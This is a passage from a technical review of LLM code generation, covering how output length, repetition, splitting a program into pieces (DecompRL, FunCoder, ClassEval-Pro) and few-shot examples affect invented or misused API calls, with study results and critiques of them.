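It is less clear that anchoring works by repairing dilution. Dilution would explain why Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.8 points on HumanEval but nothing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where the model writes almost no output that could compete with the prompt for attention. However, anchoring added only 1.1 points on the shortest third of HumanEval prompts and 11.7 on the longest third. Tian and Zhang take this as support, but a longer prompt keeps a larger share of attention for the same amount of generated code,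 so dilution by output should have affected the longest prompts least. The models may instead have had more trouble with long, demanding prompts.

Anchoring only the words that human programmers marked as important also raised pass rates on HumanEval less than anchoring the whole description, with an average gain of 3.7 points compared with 5.5. The opposite result would be more likely if models were mainly losing sight of a few key words. All of these experiments measured pass rates, so they don't show whether anchoring prevents invented calls.

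### Length or difficulty

Tian and Zhang also compared the lengths of programs that passed and failed on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Failed programs averaged 622 and passed ones 390. The table gives no unit, and the appendix measures length in characters, words and lines. Hundreds of lines would be implausible for these problems, so the figures are probably characters or words. The gap held at every level of difficulty:

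| Difficulty | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 294 | 418 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 |

Tian and Zhang conclude that more generation steps can reduce accuracy. But three difficulty levels are a coarse control, since hard problems vary a lot and the hardest may need the most code. In the table, passing solutions were shorter for hard problems than for medium ones, possibly because the models mostly solved the hard problems that have short answers.

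Failed programs might also be longer for reasons unrelated to the number of steps needed. Dou and colleagues found that incorrect programs generally contained more comments than correct ones, possibly because models explain more when a problem is complex or when they are uncertain. A model can also make a mistake first and then ramble, in which case the failure leads to the extra length.

Difficulty can lower accuracy even when solutions don't get longer. In Dou and colleagues' results, reference solutions for HumanEval+ and introductory APPS+ problems are about equally long (11.3 and 10.3 lines), but the average pass rates are 67% and 48%. The APPS+ descriptions are more than twice as long and contain much irrelevant background, so reading the task may be part of the difficulty.

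In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu and colleagues tried to separate length from complexity, but for prompts rather than output. Annotators rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 3, based on whether it needed rereading, involved several reasoning steps, required specialized knowledge or had tangled sentences. The share of programs with hallucinations fell, with fluctuations, as prompts grew to about 350 tokens, then rose. Among prompts of equal complexity, length seemed to make little difference.

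Liu and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between prompt length and hallucination runs through complexity. The 95% interval for that part was 0.0113 to 0.0725, which excludes zero, so complexity accounts for at least some of the link. The interval alone doesn't rule out a separate effect of length, so the stronger conclusion that complexity explains most of the link depends on the comparison of equally complex prompts. The result also doesn't carry over directly to output length, since a one-line prompt can lead to a very long program.

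A direct test would keep the task fixed and change only how much code comes before it. For example, an evaluator could have a model write the same function alone and as the last of ten functions, then compare the share of invented calls in that function. If the share were higher in the longer program, the function's difficulty could not explain the increase. Comparing long and short candidates for one task is easier, but it doesn't show whether the extra length caused the mistakes or resulted from them.

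There is little evidence on newer models. The models Tian and Zhang tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 33 billion parameters. Bisharat and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and three Claude models, with three examples in the prompt. GPT-5 wrote all 26 test specifications without a syntax error, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24. Only seven of GPT-5's specifications also passed the model checker, which tests whether a specification behaves correctly. The study reports pass rates for these models, but not output length relative to the reference or where errors occurred, so it cannot show whether they get worse in long output.

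### Repetition as a cause of length

Repetition often seems to make the output long, rather than long output causing redundant code. In *Code Copycat Conundrum*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open code models with 1.1 billion to 34 billion parameters on short Python and Java problems. Of the 10,399 snippets they found with repetition, 89.9% reached the token limit, because the models had got stuck and kept writing until the software cut them off.

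The study sorts the repetition into 20 patterns. Seven occur within a line, such as a number that continues as an endless string of nines. Seven involve whole statements, such as test after test with slightly different inputs. Six involve blocks, such as a function that the model defines again and again. In the Python reference solutions, 0.5% of lines repeated an earlier line. In the models' code, the figure ranged from 1.3% to 35.7%.

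Repetition generally decreased as the reference solution got longer, the opposite of what we would expect if long tasks caused redundancy. This is likely because the software allowed every model 512 tokens. A short function uses few of them, and a model that fails to stop fills the rest with copies of the function or extra tests.

The test setup probably exaggerated the problem. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a version trained to follow requests, solved only 8.2% of the Python problems in this study. Tian and Zhang report 75.6% on HumanEval and 67.0% on MBPP for the same model. They used the model's official chat format, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues gave it function signatures and descriptions directly. The repetition figures may partly reflect prompts that didn't clearly signal where the answer should end. All three instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder models also repeated more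 lines than their untuned versions, which complicates the paper's conclusion that instruction tuning reduces repetition.

Liu, Li and colleagues built DeRep, a filter that removes repetition after the model finishes. It first checks for repetition within a line, then compares neighboring lines, then neighboring blocks of two or more lines. Lines or blocks count as repeats if their word-based similarity score is at least 0.65 out of 1. The filter keeps the first copy and deletes the others, so A, B, B, B, C becomes A, B, C. It also removes a last copy that the token limit cut short.

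On Python problems with six versions of DeepSeek-Coder, DeRep lowered the average of three repetition measures from 30.7 to 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 and raised the pass rate from 10.8% to 33.3%. Much of that gain in pass rate probably comes from deleting the unfinished copy at the end of the output, since one incomplete statement can stop a whole Python file from running. A repetition penalty, a standard setting that makes tokens less likely once the model has used them, cut repetition further, to 1.7. But the pass rate reached only 14.9%, and for one model it fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. Correct code has to reuse variable names and keywords, so penalizing every repeated token can easily break it.

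DeRep reduced repetition much less on real work, in a week-long trial at a partner company where Liu, Li and colleagues applied it to 5,000 code completions in several languages. The share of repeated lines fell from 19.9% to 18.3%, and the share of similar lines from 47.3% to 45.8%. The paper describes feedback from over 50 users as positive but does not report whether the code edited in the trial still worked.

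That omission matters because similar lines can all be necessary. One of the study's examples of repetition is the three statements `int i = 0;`, `int j = 0;` and `int k = 0;`. Keeping only the first would leave `j` and `k` undefined if the program used them later. A filter like this should therefore run before the tests, so that they can catch a harmful deletion. Recording why each output ended also helps. A program that reached the token limit is probably incomplete, and repetition is one of the first things to look for.

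Output can also be far too long without being repetitive. When the open-weight models in Bisharat and colleagues' study completed the second half of a TLA+ file, they wrote on average 3.46 times as much as the reference. When they filled a gap in the middle, they wrote 2.24 times as much. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Length when completing the second half | Files that parsed, out of 26 |
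|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.84 × reference | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (default version) | 9.15 × reference | 5 |
| QwQ | 7.71 × reference | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.16 × reference | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.09 × reference | 3 |

QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote nearly eight times too much and still had the most files that parsed. Its reasoning leaked into the file in all 26 cases, which explains at least some of the excess. Llama 3.3 70B wrote almost exactly the right amount, but only two of its files parsed. Across these models, excess length was a poor predictor of syntax errors. The study did not measure how much of the excess was redundant code.

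Short functions can also contain needless code. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) examined 492 answers to HumanEval+ from three models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The benchmark's reference solutions average 11 lines. About a third of the answers had more than one inefficiency, a category that includes wrong logic and poor readability as well as wasted computation. The study did not compare short answers with long ones, so it cannot show whether the number of inefficiencies per line changes with length.

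## Splitting a program into shorter pieces

Decomposition means splitting a program into shorter pieces that the model generates separately. Shorter output has not been shown to contain fewer invented calls per line, so the main reason to split a program is that a programmer can test a short function with stated inputs and outputs before any other code depends on it.

### From plan to program

The work starts with a plan, which lists the functions without any code inside them. Each one has a signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and a docstring that describes what it does. For the earlier example program, which averaged the last n numbers in a YAML file, the plan might be:

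```python
def load_numbers(path: str) -> list[float]:
    """Read a YAML file that holds one list of numbers."""

def mean_of_last(numbers: list[float], n: int) -> float:
    """Return the mean of the last n numbers.
    For example, mean_of_last([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) returns 3.5."""
```

The programmer or a script then requests one function at a time. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) put the task and the whole plan into each request, name the function to write, and tell the model that it can call the other functions without defining them.

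Each function is tested separately as soon as the model writes it. In the example above, the off-by-one version of `mean_of_last` returns 2.0, so a test catches it without any YAML file. In the original program, that bug could appear only after the invented package and method were fixed. If a function calls others in the plan, those should be written first, or its tests will fail because of the missing code. The assembled program needs tests too, since the plan may be wrong.

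### What separate generation buys

Decugis and colleagues describe the difference from ordinary generation with two factorizations. Let $x$ be the task, $D$ the plan and $I_1, \dots, I_n$ the code of the functions. When a model writes the whole program in one go, each function can depend on all the code before it:

$$P(D, I_1, \dots, I_n \mid x) = P(D \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(I_i \mid D, I_1, \dots, I_{i-1}, x)$$

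When it writes each function separately, the function depends only on the task and the plan:

$$P(D, I_1, \dots, I_n \mid x) = P(D \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(I_i \mid D, x)$$

With the second method, the model can't adapt a function to the code it has already written, but any version of one function can be combined with any version of the others. If the model writes four versions of each of five functions, those 20 functions combine into 4⁵ = 1,024 programs. In general, k versions of each of n functions take nk + 1 model calls, including one for the plan, and give kⁿ programs. The 1,024 programs are much less useful than 1,024 independent attempts, though, because they all share one plan and reuse the same 20 functions.

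### Why each piece needs its own check

Splitting a program doesn't by itself reduce the number of invented API calls if the rate per call stays the same, as the earlier example of 50 calls showed. Similarly, if five functions are each correct 80% of the time, the whole program is correct 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, however many requests the model took to write them.

Now suppose that the model writes four versions of each function and a perfect test picks out a correct one if there is one. Each function then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%, and all five succeed 99% of the time. If the model instead writes four complete programs, which is the same amount of code, a perfect test finds a correct program only 80% of the time. The chance is lower because one incorrect function makes a whole program incorrect, even if the other four functions are correct.

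Trying every combination in the assembled program with a perfect test could also reach 99%, but it might take 1,024 runs, compared with at most 20 for testing the functions separately. With ten functions, it might take about a million runs, compared with at most 40.

The 99% depends on assumptions that real projects rarely meet. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation, with five functions | Chance of a correct program |
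|---|---|
| One version of each, no tests | 33% |
| Four independent versions of each, perfect tests | 99% |
| The tests let through 20% of wrong versions | 78% |
| The plan is wrong 30% of the time | 69% |
| The model can never write 15% of the functions | 44% |

In the last row, the model still gets 80% of functions right on average, but its failures are concentrated in functions that it always gets wrong, where extra samples don't help. Invented APIs may often cause this kind of failure, since a model that doesn't know a library function's real name is likely to get it wrong in all four versions. The 78% assumes that the pipeline keeps the first version to pass and that the tests never reject correct code.

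Decugis and colleagues tested a related assumption, that functions which work individually also work together. They took 20 plans for programming-contest problems that had each produced at least one passing program, and ran every combination of four versions of each function. For 17 of the plans, a combination passed exactly when each of its functions worked individually. Across all 20, this rule was wrong for 34 of 1,376 combinations, so functions rarely clashed in these short programs. However, the sample excluded plans that never worked, and the test doesn't show whether the four versions of a function tend to fail together.

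### Adding tests for each method

Classes are harder to split because their methods (functions that belong to the class) share data and call one another. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, had eight models write 100 Python classes with 412 methods in total. Without tests, writing methods one at a time, with the earlier ones visible, beat writing the whole class for only two of the eight models, and writing each method separately did worse for all eight, by 5 to 25 percentage points.

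The researchers then gave the model a set of tests with each method, ran them, and allowed up to three repairs. On a separate set of hidden tests, the share of fully correct classes rose by 12 to 26 points over each model's best result without tests. gpt-oss-120B improved the most, from 45% to 71%.

Repair can explain at most about 12 points of the 26-point gain, because only 12 of the 100 classes from gpt-oss-120B needed any repair. Most of the rest probably came from the tests in the prompt, which specify exactly what each method should do. The study had no comparison in which a model wrote the whole class with the same tests in its prompt, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on splitting.

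Liang and colleagues also describe a "composition gap", in which gpt-oss-120B got 91% of methods right but only 71% of classes. A class in this benchmark has about four methods, so if each method independently had a 91% chance of being right, about 68% of classes would be correct. The gap therefore isn't evidence that correct methods fail when combined. Better evidence is that classes whose methods call one another did about 8 to 16 points worse than the rest, though they may also be harder in other ways.

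### DecompRL: training a model to split

Models not trained for separate generation tend to do it badly. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 11.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench when Decugis and colleagues prompted it to plan and then write each function. It solved 14.0% when it wrote whole programs with about the same number of tokens, roughly 4,000 per problem. With Llama 3.1 8B on another contest benchmark, separate generation lowered the share of problems solved from 26.6% to 14.5% at an equal token budget.

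Decugis and colleagues call this loss a "format tax" and suggest that models see too little modular code in training. In one large set of contest solutions, only 65% contained any functions. A wrong plan also does more damage in this setup, because every combination built from it will be wrong.

DecompRL trains the model to split problems better by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. One copy of the model writes plans and another writes the functions. The planner trains first while the other copy stays fixed, and then they swap. A combination earns 1 if it passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of many combinations are then summarized by

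$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r_i/\beta}\right)$$

which lies between their average and their maximum. At the setting used for Qwen, β = 0.07, the score is already 0.68 when just 1% of combinations pass, so the training strongly rewards finding any solution at all. A plan gets credit for how much the score would drop without the programs built from it.

After training, Qwen solved 18.0% of the problems, generating about 4,000 tokens per problem. Whole-program generation still solved more after GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems solved at different token counts.

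| Tokens per problem | Whole programs, no extra training | Whole programs, GRPO | Whole programs, trained for several attempts | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL doesn't move ahead until somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and its lead stays small. The benchmark has 279 problems, so two points is about six problems. The top rows of the table are the relevant ones for a developer who wants one working function in a few seconds, and whole programs do better there.

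Generating the pieces separately saves many tokens per program tested. Producing 512 programs takes about 4,000 tokens by recombining pieces and 198,000 by writing each program whole. But all 512 programs still have to run, and running them took most of the time. When the steps ran one after another, total time fell by only 15%. When they ran in parallel, the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 times, depending on the mix of hardware. The method also needs tests good enough to find one correct program among thousands of combinations.

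### FunCoder and CodeChain

FunCoder, which Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, needs no extra training and plans while writing code. In the "divide" stage, the model writes the main function and gives only signatures and docstrings for any helper functions it calls. It then writes each helper the same way, until the functions are too simple to split. In the "conquer" stage, it works back up, rewriting each function with its helpers' code available. FunCoder samples several versions of each function, runs them on model-generated inputs, and keeps the version whose outputs agree most with those of the others.

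The researchers added these steps one at a time, using GPT-3.5 on HumanEval:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 68.3% | 887 |
| Divide | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Divide and conquer | 78.7% | 3,343 |
| Divide and conquer, choosing among 11 by model-written tests | 80.5% | 5,408 |
| Divide and conquer, choosing among 11 by agreement | 85.4% | 5,402 |

Every step seems to help, but the token budgets differ. A fairer comparison is with CodeT, which samples 11 whole programs and chooses among them with model-written tests. CodeT solved 81.1% of the problems, one more problem than divide and conquer with the same kind of selection. Splitting added no measurable benefit once both methods could choose among 11 candidates. HumanEval solutions may be too short to leave much to split.

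On harder contest problems, FunCoder scored 31.4% with GPT-3.5 and 48.6% with GPT-4, compared with 23.2% and 44.0% for CodeT. But FunCoder also chose among candidates by agreement instead of by tests, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from splitting.

Le, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *CodeChain* that modular prompting alone can lower correctness. When they asked GPT-3.5 to outline functions first and then write them all in the same answer, pass@1 on validation problems from APPS fell from 26.0% to 22.4%.

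CodeChain makes up for this loss by reusing the pieces. It samples 20 programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and groups similar functions from the rest. It then prompts the model again with a typical function from each group to reuse or adapt. One round of this raised pass@1 to 35.1%.

Much of that gain comes from the tests. When the new prompt contained typical whole programs instead of functions, modular prompting reached 21.7% without the test filter and 30.2% with it. Ordinary prompting with the same filter reached 27.7%, so modularity added 2.5 points. Switching from whole programs to individual functions in the prompt added another five points. On the final test problems, CodeChain improved on plain GPT-3.5 by 7.9 points, but by only 2.8 when both used model-written tests to choose their answers. The gains peaked in the fourth round of revision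 and then fell slightly, possibly because the programs had begun to fit the few example tests too closely.

### The dispute over modular code

Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 that modular example code helps a model write better programs. They had used GPT-3.5 to rewrite example solutions in modular form. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, suspected that the rewriting had improved the examples in other ways.

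In a test of this, GPT-3.5 split ordinary solutions into functions, and programmers then merged the functions back by hand, so that the two versions differed only in modularity. With two examples in the prompt, four of five models did slightly better on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, when the examples were the merged versions. On APPS, both models tested did slightly better with the modular versions. Across 100 other examples, greater modularity correlated weakly with lower pass rates (−0.34 and −0.21 for the two models tested).

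The rewriting itself helped in several cases, which supports what Kang and colleagues suspected. Their study is sometimes relevant to choosing examples, but it doesn't test decomposition, because the models still wrote each program whole and nobody checked its functions separately. It shows that code split into functions isn't necessarily easier for a model to imitate.

### Mismatches, duplicates and wrong plans

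Splitting a program can also cause hallucinations. The functions in the plan call one another, and a model that can't see a function's code may guess its name or parameters. In one failure that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClassEval-Pro*, the assembled class stored a value as `self._session_id`, but a method written separately read `self.session_id`, which did not exist. In another, a model added a required `table` argument to a method that should have found the table itself, breaking the code that called it. Such project-specific calls are common enough in real work that *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) builds a benchmark from them.

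ClassEval-Pro has 300 Python classes with about nine methods each. The researchers compared five ways of writing them, all without tests to guide the model. The table shows the share of classes that were fully correct on the first attempt.

| Model | Whole class | One method at a time | Each part separately | Helpers first | Helpers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
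| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 45.4% | 1.3% | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6% | 37.9% | 13.5% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 38.3% | 7.5% | 38.6% | 35.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.1% | 32.7% | 21.7% | 31.5% | 44.5% |

Separate generation did worst for every model. Gemini's 1.3% is probably due to a problem in assembling the parts, since only 8% of its individual methods passed. In this study, the models wrote even the import statements and the class definition separately. The losses were smaller in the study by Liang and colleagues, perhaps because every request included a finished constructor, the method that sets up a class's shared data. The classes were also less than half as long. The plan should therefore list the shared data, with exact names, before the model writes any methods.

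Working out how methods depend on each other and writing them in that order raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.4 points but lowered Kimi K2's by 13.6. GPT-5.1's starting score was unusually low, below that of a 30-billion-parameter model, so its gain may not carry over to other models. These models are all from 2025, and splitting may be less harmful or less necessary for newer ones.

Models also make mistakes when they choose the order. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the models proposed an impossible order for 3 to 11 of the 100 classes, often because they followed the everyday meaning of the names. For example, a model might put "extract" before "format" even when the extracting method calls the formatting one. A script can check the proposed order against the list of dependencies, but it can't detect a dependency missing from the list.

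Plans can add redundant code too. One problem in DecompRL is to find the smallest number, at least as large as n, whose binary form is all ones. The trained Qwen model's plan had six functions, including both `smallest_number` and `smallestNumber`, a bit counter that the entry function never called, and a `main` described as a placeholder. The resulting programs passed, but the expression `(1 << n.bit_length()) - 1` is enough to solve the problem.

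In mathematics problems, FunCoder's most common helpers included `factorial`, `gcd`, `combinations` and `binomial_coefficient`. The last two usually mean the same thing, and Python's `math` module already covers all four. Checking the plan before generating code can catch functions that nothing calls, duplicates, and helpers that the standard library or the project already has.

### How small a piece should be

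The best size for a piece is probably the largest that the model usually gets right within a few samples and that has a clear test. A short trial can find this size. If a function passes in half of its samples, four samples include a correct one 94% of the time, and eight do so 99.6% of the time. Five such functions would all succeed 72% of the time with four samples each and 98% with eight. At a pass rate of 5%, four samples have only a 19% chance of including a correct one, so the function needs a smaller scope or better information, such as documentation.

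A good place to split a program is where the inputs and outputs are easy to state. `mean_of_last` is a good piece because anyone can work out the right answer for four numbers. Splitting it into individual lines would go too far, because each line would need a description longer than its code. Two functions that depend heavily on the details of each other's data are usually better kept together.

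Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, and a high count is a rough sign that a function is too large. Straight-line code scores 1, and each loop or simple condition adds 1. Kang and colleagues cite two traditional thresholds, 5 and 10, above which a function may benefit from splitting. These thresholds come from human programming, and Kang and colleagues did not test them as piece sizes for models. The faulty YAML program scores only 3, so the reason to split it was not its complexity but the need to test its arithmetic separately from its file reading.

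How far to split a program also depends on the sampling budget. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Decugis and colleagues found that models with larger plans improved faster as the number of plans per problem rose from 10 to 100. But training pushed the plans toward fewer functions, and a plan with one function amounts to generating the whole program at once. With only a few samples per task, it is better to start with large pieces and split only those that keep failing.

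### Splitting and invented APIs

The studies of DecompRL, FunCoder and CodeChain and the two studies of classes measure whether programs pass tests. None compares the share of invented API calls with and without splitting, so their gains don't show that splitting reduces hallucination.

ClassEval-Pro comes closest, with a hand-labeled sample of 500 failures. Its "dependency errors" cover missing or misused fields, methods and libraries. They made up 44% of the failures when a model wrote the whole class, 53% when it wrote one method at a time, and 37% when it wrote the parts separately. These are shares of failures rather than error rates, and each comes from the model that did best with that approach. Writing the parts separately had the smallest share but could still have produced the most dependency errors, because far more of its classes failed.

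Two other systems split tasks to deal with unfamiliar APIs. *ExploraCoder* (2024) divides a task into steps and has the model write several short experimental snippets for each. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and keeps one that produced valid output. If every snippet for a step crashes, the model tries to debug them. The model then uses the chosen snippet and its output to help with the next step, so later pieces depend on earlier ones, unlike in DecompRL. Running each snippet should expose an invented function almost immediately, but a snippet that uses a real function for the wrong purpose can still run without errors.

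*iPanda* (2025) writes programs that test whether software follows a communication protocol. It retrieves similar example code from the protocol library's files, then has the model write a subprogram for each step. Its definition of hallucination includes nonexistent classes and attributes as well as wrong uses of real ones.

FunCoder and CodeChain also combine all three measures by splitting the work, putting worked examples in the prompt and running the resulting code, but their ablations don't show how much the examples contributed. FunCoder's ablation adds dividing, conquering and selection in turn, and does not include a version without examples. CodeChain's varies the modular prompt, the test filter and the reused code, but uses the same worked example throughout.

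## Putting example snippets in the prompt

Studies seem to disagree about how much worked examples in the prompt help. In one, a single snippet cut incorrect API use by over a third for GPT-3.5, while in another, an example made no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from what the example contained.

### What an example can convey

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the actual request. The examples can show a model the output format, the rough length of the answer, and which functions to call in what order. Names that appear in the examples become more probable in the answer, so a model that can't recall a function's name can copy it from there. However, it still has to guess any function that the examples leave out.

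The prompt below contains an example followed by a request for `load_numbers`, the YAML function from the earlier plan. The example uses the same library for a different task.

```python
# Task: return the "name" entry of a YAML settings file.
from pathlib import Path
import yaml

def read_name(path: str) -> str:
    text = Path(path).read_text()
    return yaml.safe_load(text)["name"]

# Task: return the numbers in a YAML file that holds one list.
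def load_numbers(path: str) -> list[float]:
```

The next prompt makes the same request after an example that has nothing to do with YAML.

```python
# Task: count the vowels in a word.
def count_vowels(word: str) -> int:
    return sum(letter in "aeiou" for letter in word.lower())

# Task: return the numbers in a YAML file that holds one list.
def load_numbers(path: str) -> list[float]:
```

Both examples should lead the model to write a short function without explanation. Only the first contains the import name `yaml`, the method `read_text` and the function `safe_load`, in the order that `load_numbers` needs them. It should therefore make the model less likely to invent names like `fastyamlparser` and `read_lines`, while the vowel counter should have little effect on this. Neither example would help much with a request to write a YAML file, because neither shows `safe_dump`.

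### Relevant and irrelevant examples in RobustAPI

Zhong and Wang (2024) ran the closest controlled test of this difference in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* Their benchmark, RobustAPI, contains 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java APIs. They kept only questions whose posted answer misused the API, so the set is probably harder than everyday questions. Each model answered with no example, with one irrelevant example, or with one relevant example that used the same API correctly for a different task.

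A checker parsed each answer and compared its calls and control structures with 41 usage rules. For example, a program should close a file after writing to it and handle the exceptions that a file operation can raise. Breaking such a rule means misusing a real API rather than inventing one. Every name in the code exists, so looking up the names won't catch the misuse, and the program may run well until a file is missing or the system runs out of file handles. By the perfect-debugger test, misuse is a code error, because adding the missing step doesn't change what the code relies on.

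The table shows the share of compilable answers that misused the API, followed by the share of all answers that compiled.

| Model | Misuse: no example | Misuse: irrelevant | Misuse: relevant | Compiled: no example | Compiled: irrelevant | Compiled: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 68% | 39% | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 70% | 54% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 61% | 64% | 9% | 80% | 73% |
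| Vicuna 1.5 | 46% | 58% | 43% | 37% | 84% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | 42% | 76% | 64% | 41% | 96% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, instruct | 48% | 59% | 38% | 50% | 97% | 86% |

These models are old, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison between conditions is still useful. Llama 2 looks best with no example only because most of its answers contained no code. An irrelevant example fixed that just by demonstrating the format, so comparing the two kinds of example better isolates the effect of the API information. For five of the six models, misuse was 11 to 30 percentage points lower with the relevant example than with the irrelevant one.

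However, all six models wrote compilable code less often with the relevant example than with the irrelevant one. With the relevant example, the share of all questions with an answer that compiled and broke no rule rose from 29% to 50% for GPT-3.5, from 27% to 41% for GPT-4 and from 40% to 53% for the instruct version of DeepSeek-Coder. It barely changed for Vicuna and the base version of DeepSeek-Coder, and fell from 31% to 26% for Llama 2.

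Stating the usage rules in words didn't help GPT-3.5, which misused the API in 65% of compilable answers with the rules and 63% with no help. In one case, Zhong and Wang asked it to write text to a file with Java's `PrintWriter`, and it handled exceptions only after seeing an example that did so.

All the answers to that question, as printed in the paper, also call `new PrintWriter("f.txt", true)`, although `PrintWriter` has no constructor that takes a file name and a boolean. The printed code may be abridged. Still, a checker that looks for the right sequence of calls could easily pass an invented constructor, so RobustAPI provides only indirect evidence about hallucination.

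### Examples for unfamiliar libraries

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, come closer to testing for invented names. They used two recent Python libraries, ndonnx for array calculations and numba-cuda for running code on graphics processors. When they asked models for the exact signature of each function, the best model was right about 7% of the time for numba-cuda and 0.2% for ndonnx. They then added four worked examples to each prompt. The examples came from a collection of model-written programs that had passed several checks, and they chose the ones most similar to the request. The table shows the share of generated programs that ran without an error.

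| Model and library | No help | Four examples | Descriptions of exactly the functions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ndonnx | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, numba-cuda | 27% | 53% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 23% | 33% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 23% | 50% | 29% |

The examples helped in every case, and pass rates rose too, from 23% to 42% for Qwen on ndonnx. For numba-cuda, the examples also worked better than the descriptions, even though the descriptions came from an idealized search that never missed a needed function. This may be because GPU code has to arrange its calls in a particular way, which an example shows but a list of signatures doesn't. Programs that ran may still have avoided the library altogether, so these figures are not hallucination rates.

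### Why PROBE found no effect

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, got a very different result. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each model wrote five programs for each of 1,651 contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Adding an example to the prompt changed the average pass@1 by 0.00, and no model gained more than one percentage point.

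The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the example in PROBE contained no code. It was one of the problem's test cases, an input with its expected output, so it couldn't show the model how to use an API. Nogueira and colleagues say the example added so little because the basic prompt already described the input and output formats. Contest problems mostly require an algorithm rather than an unfamiliar library, so even a code snippet might have helped less there than in RobustAPI. The studies also measured different outcomes. PROBE counted programs that passed tests, while RobustAPI checked whether code followed usage rules but not whether it did what the question asked.

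Real code in the example doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *UniPar* (2025) tested models on translating code between parallel programming systems. One or two example translations barely changed how often the output compiled, and with three it compiled less often. Llama 3.3 70B made syntax errors even on some programs that were similar or identical to the example. *UniPar* attributes this to examples conveying the overall structure of an answer better than its fine details. Function names and parameters are also fine details, so examples may not convey them well.

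Feedback helped much more than examples in PROBE. When a program failed, the model received the compiler or runtime error, or a note that the program had timed out or given wrong output, and could retry up to twice. Pass@1 rose by five points on average, and by four to seven points for individual models. Most of this gain came from a four-point drop in compilation errors, such as missing imports and undeclared variables. Rust improved most, with compilation errors down eight points and pass@1 up six.

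That comparison favors feedback because it allowed up to three attempts and used the tests to decide when to retry. Without feedback, pass@5 was up to about 12 points higher than pass@1, so sampling three independent programs and keeping one that passed might have helped about as much. The later section on sandboxes covers repair from error messages in more detail.

### How examples mislead

Models can copy parts of an example that don't suit the task. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five models the documentation of 133 functions from Ivy, a machine-learning library. Each entry included an example that called the right function but didn't produce the result the task required. Four of the models did better without the example. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite improved from 69% to 80%, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved only one more task. The fifth, a model trained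 to reason before answering, did slightly better with the example.

Even with only an imperfect example, each of the five models solved 17 to 31 percentage points more tasks than with neither an example nor documentation.

One task needed the padding option `'SAME'`, but the example used `'VALID'` and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied it. The model also passed `strides` by name, which the function doesn't allow. After Chen, Chen and colleagues added four examples, two with each padding option, the model got both details right. This is only one case, but showing the same function with different settings may help.

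Models also copy wrong names from example code. In another experiment, the researchers added a false prefix to function names, turning `ivy.add` into `ivy.func_add`. When the false names were in the example code, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate on four less common libraries fell by 37% relative to its normal level. When they were only in the written description and parameter list, it fell by 3%. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the same drops, while the 32B version's pass rate fell by only 5% and 3%. When the false names used synonyms instead of prefixes, the models showed no clear preference for the names in the code.

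An outdated call in an example could easily spread the same way, and old public snippets contain many such calls. Zhong and Wang cite a study in which 43% of the Stack Overflow posts examined contained deprecated APIs, which the library's developers advise against using. Another study they cite found API misuse in 31% of the site's code examples. A snippet with many upvotes may therefore be a worse example than an ordinary function from the project's own tested code.

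### Examples written by the model

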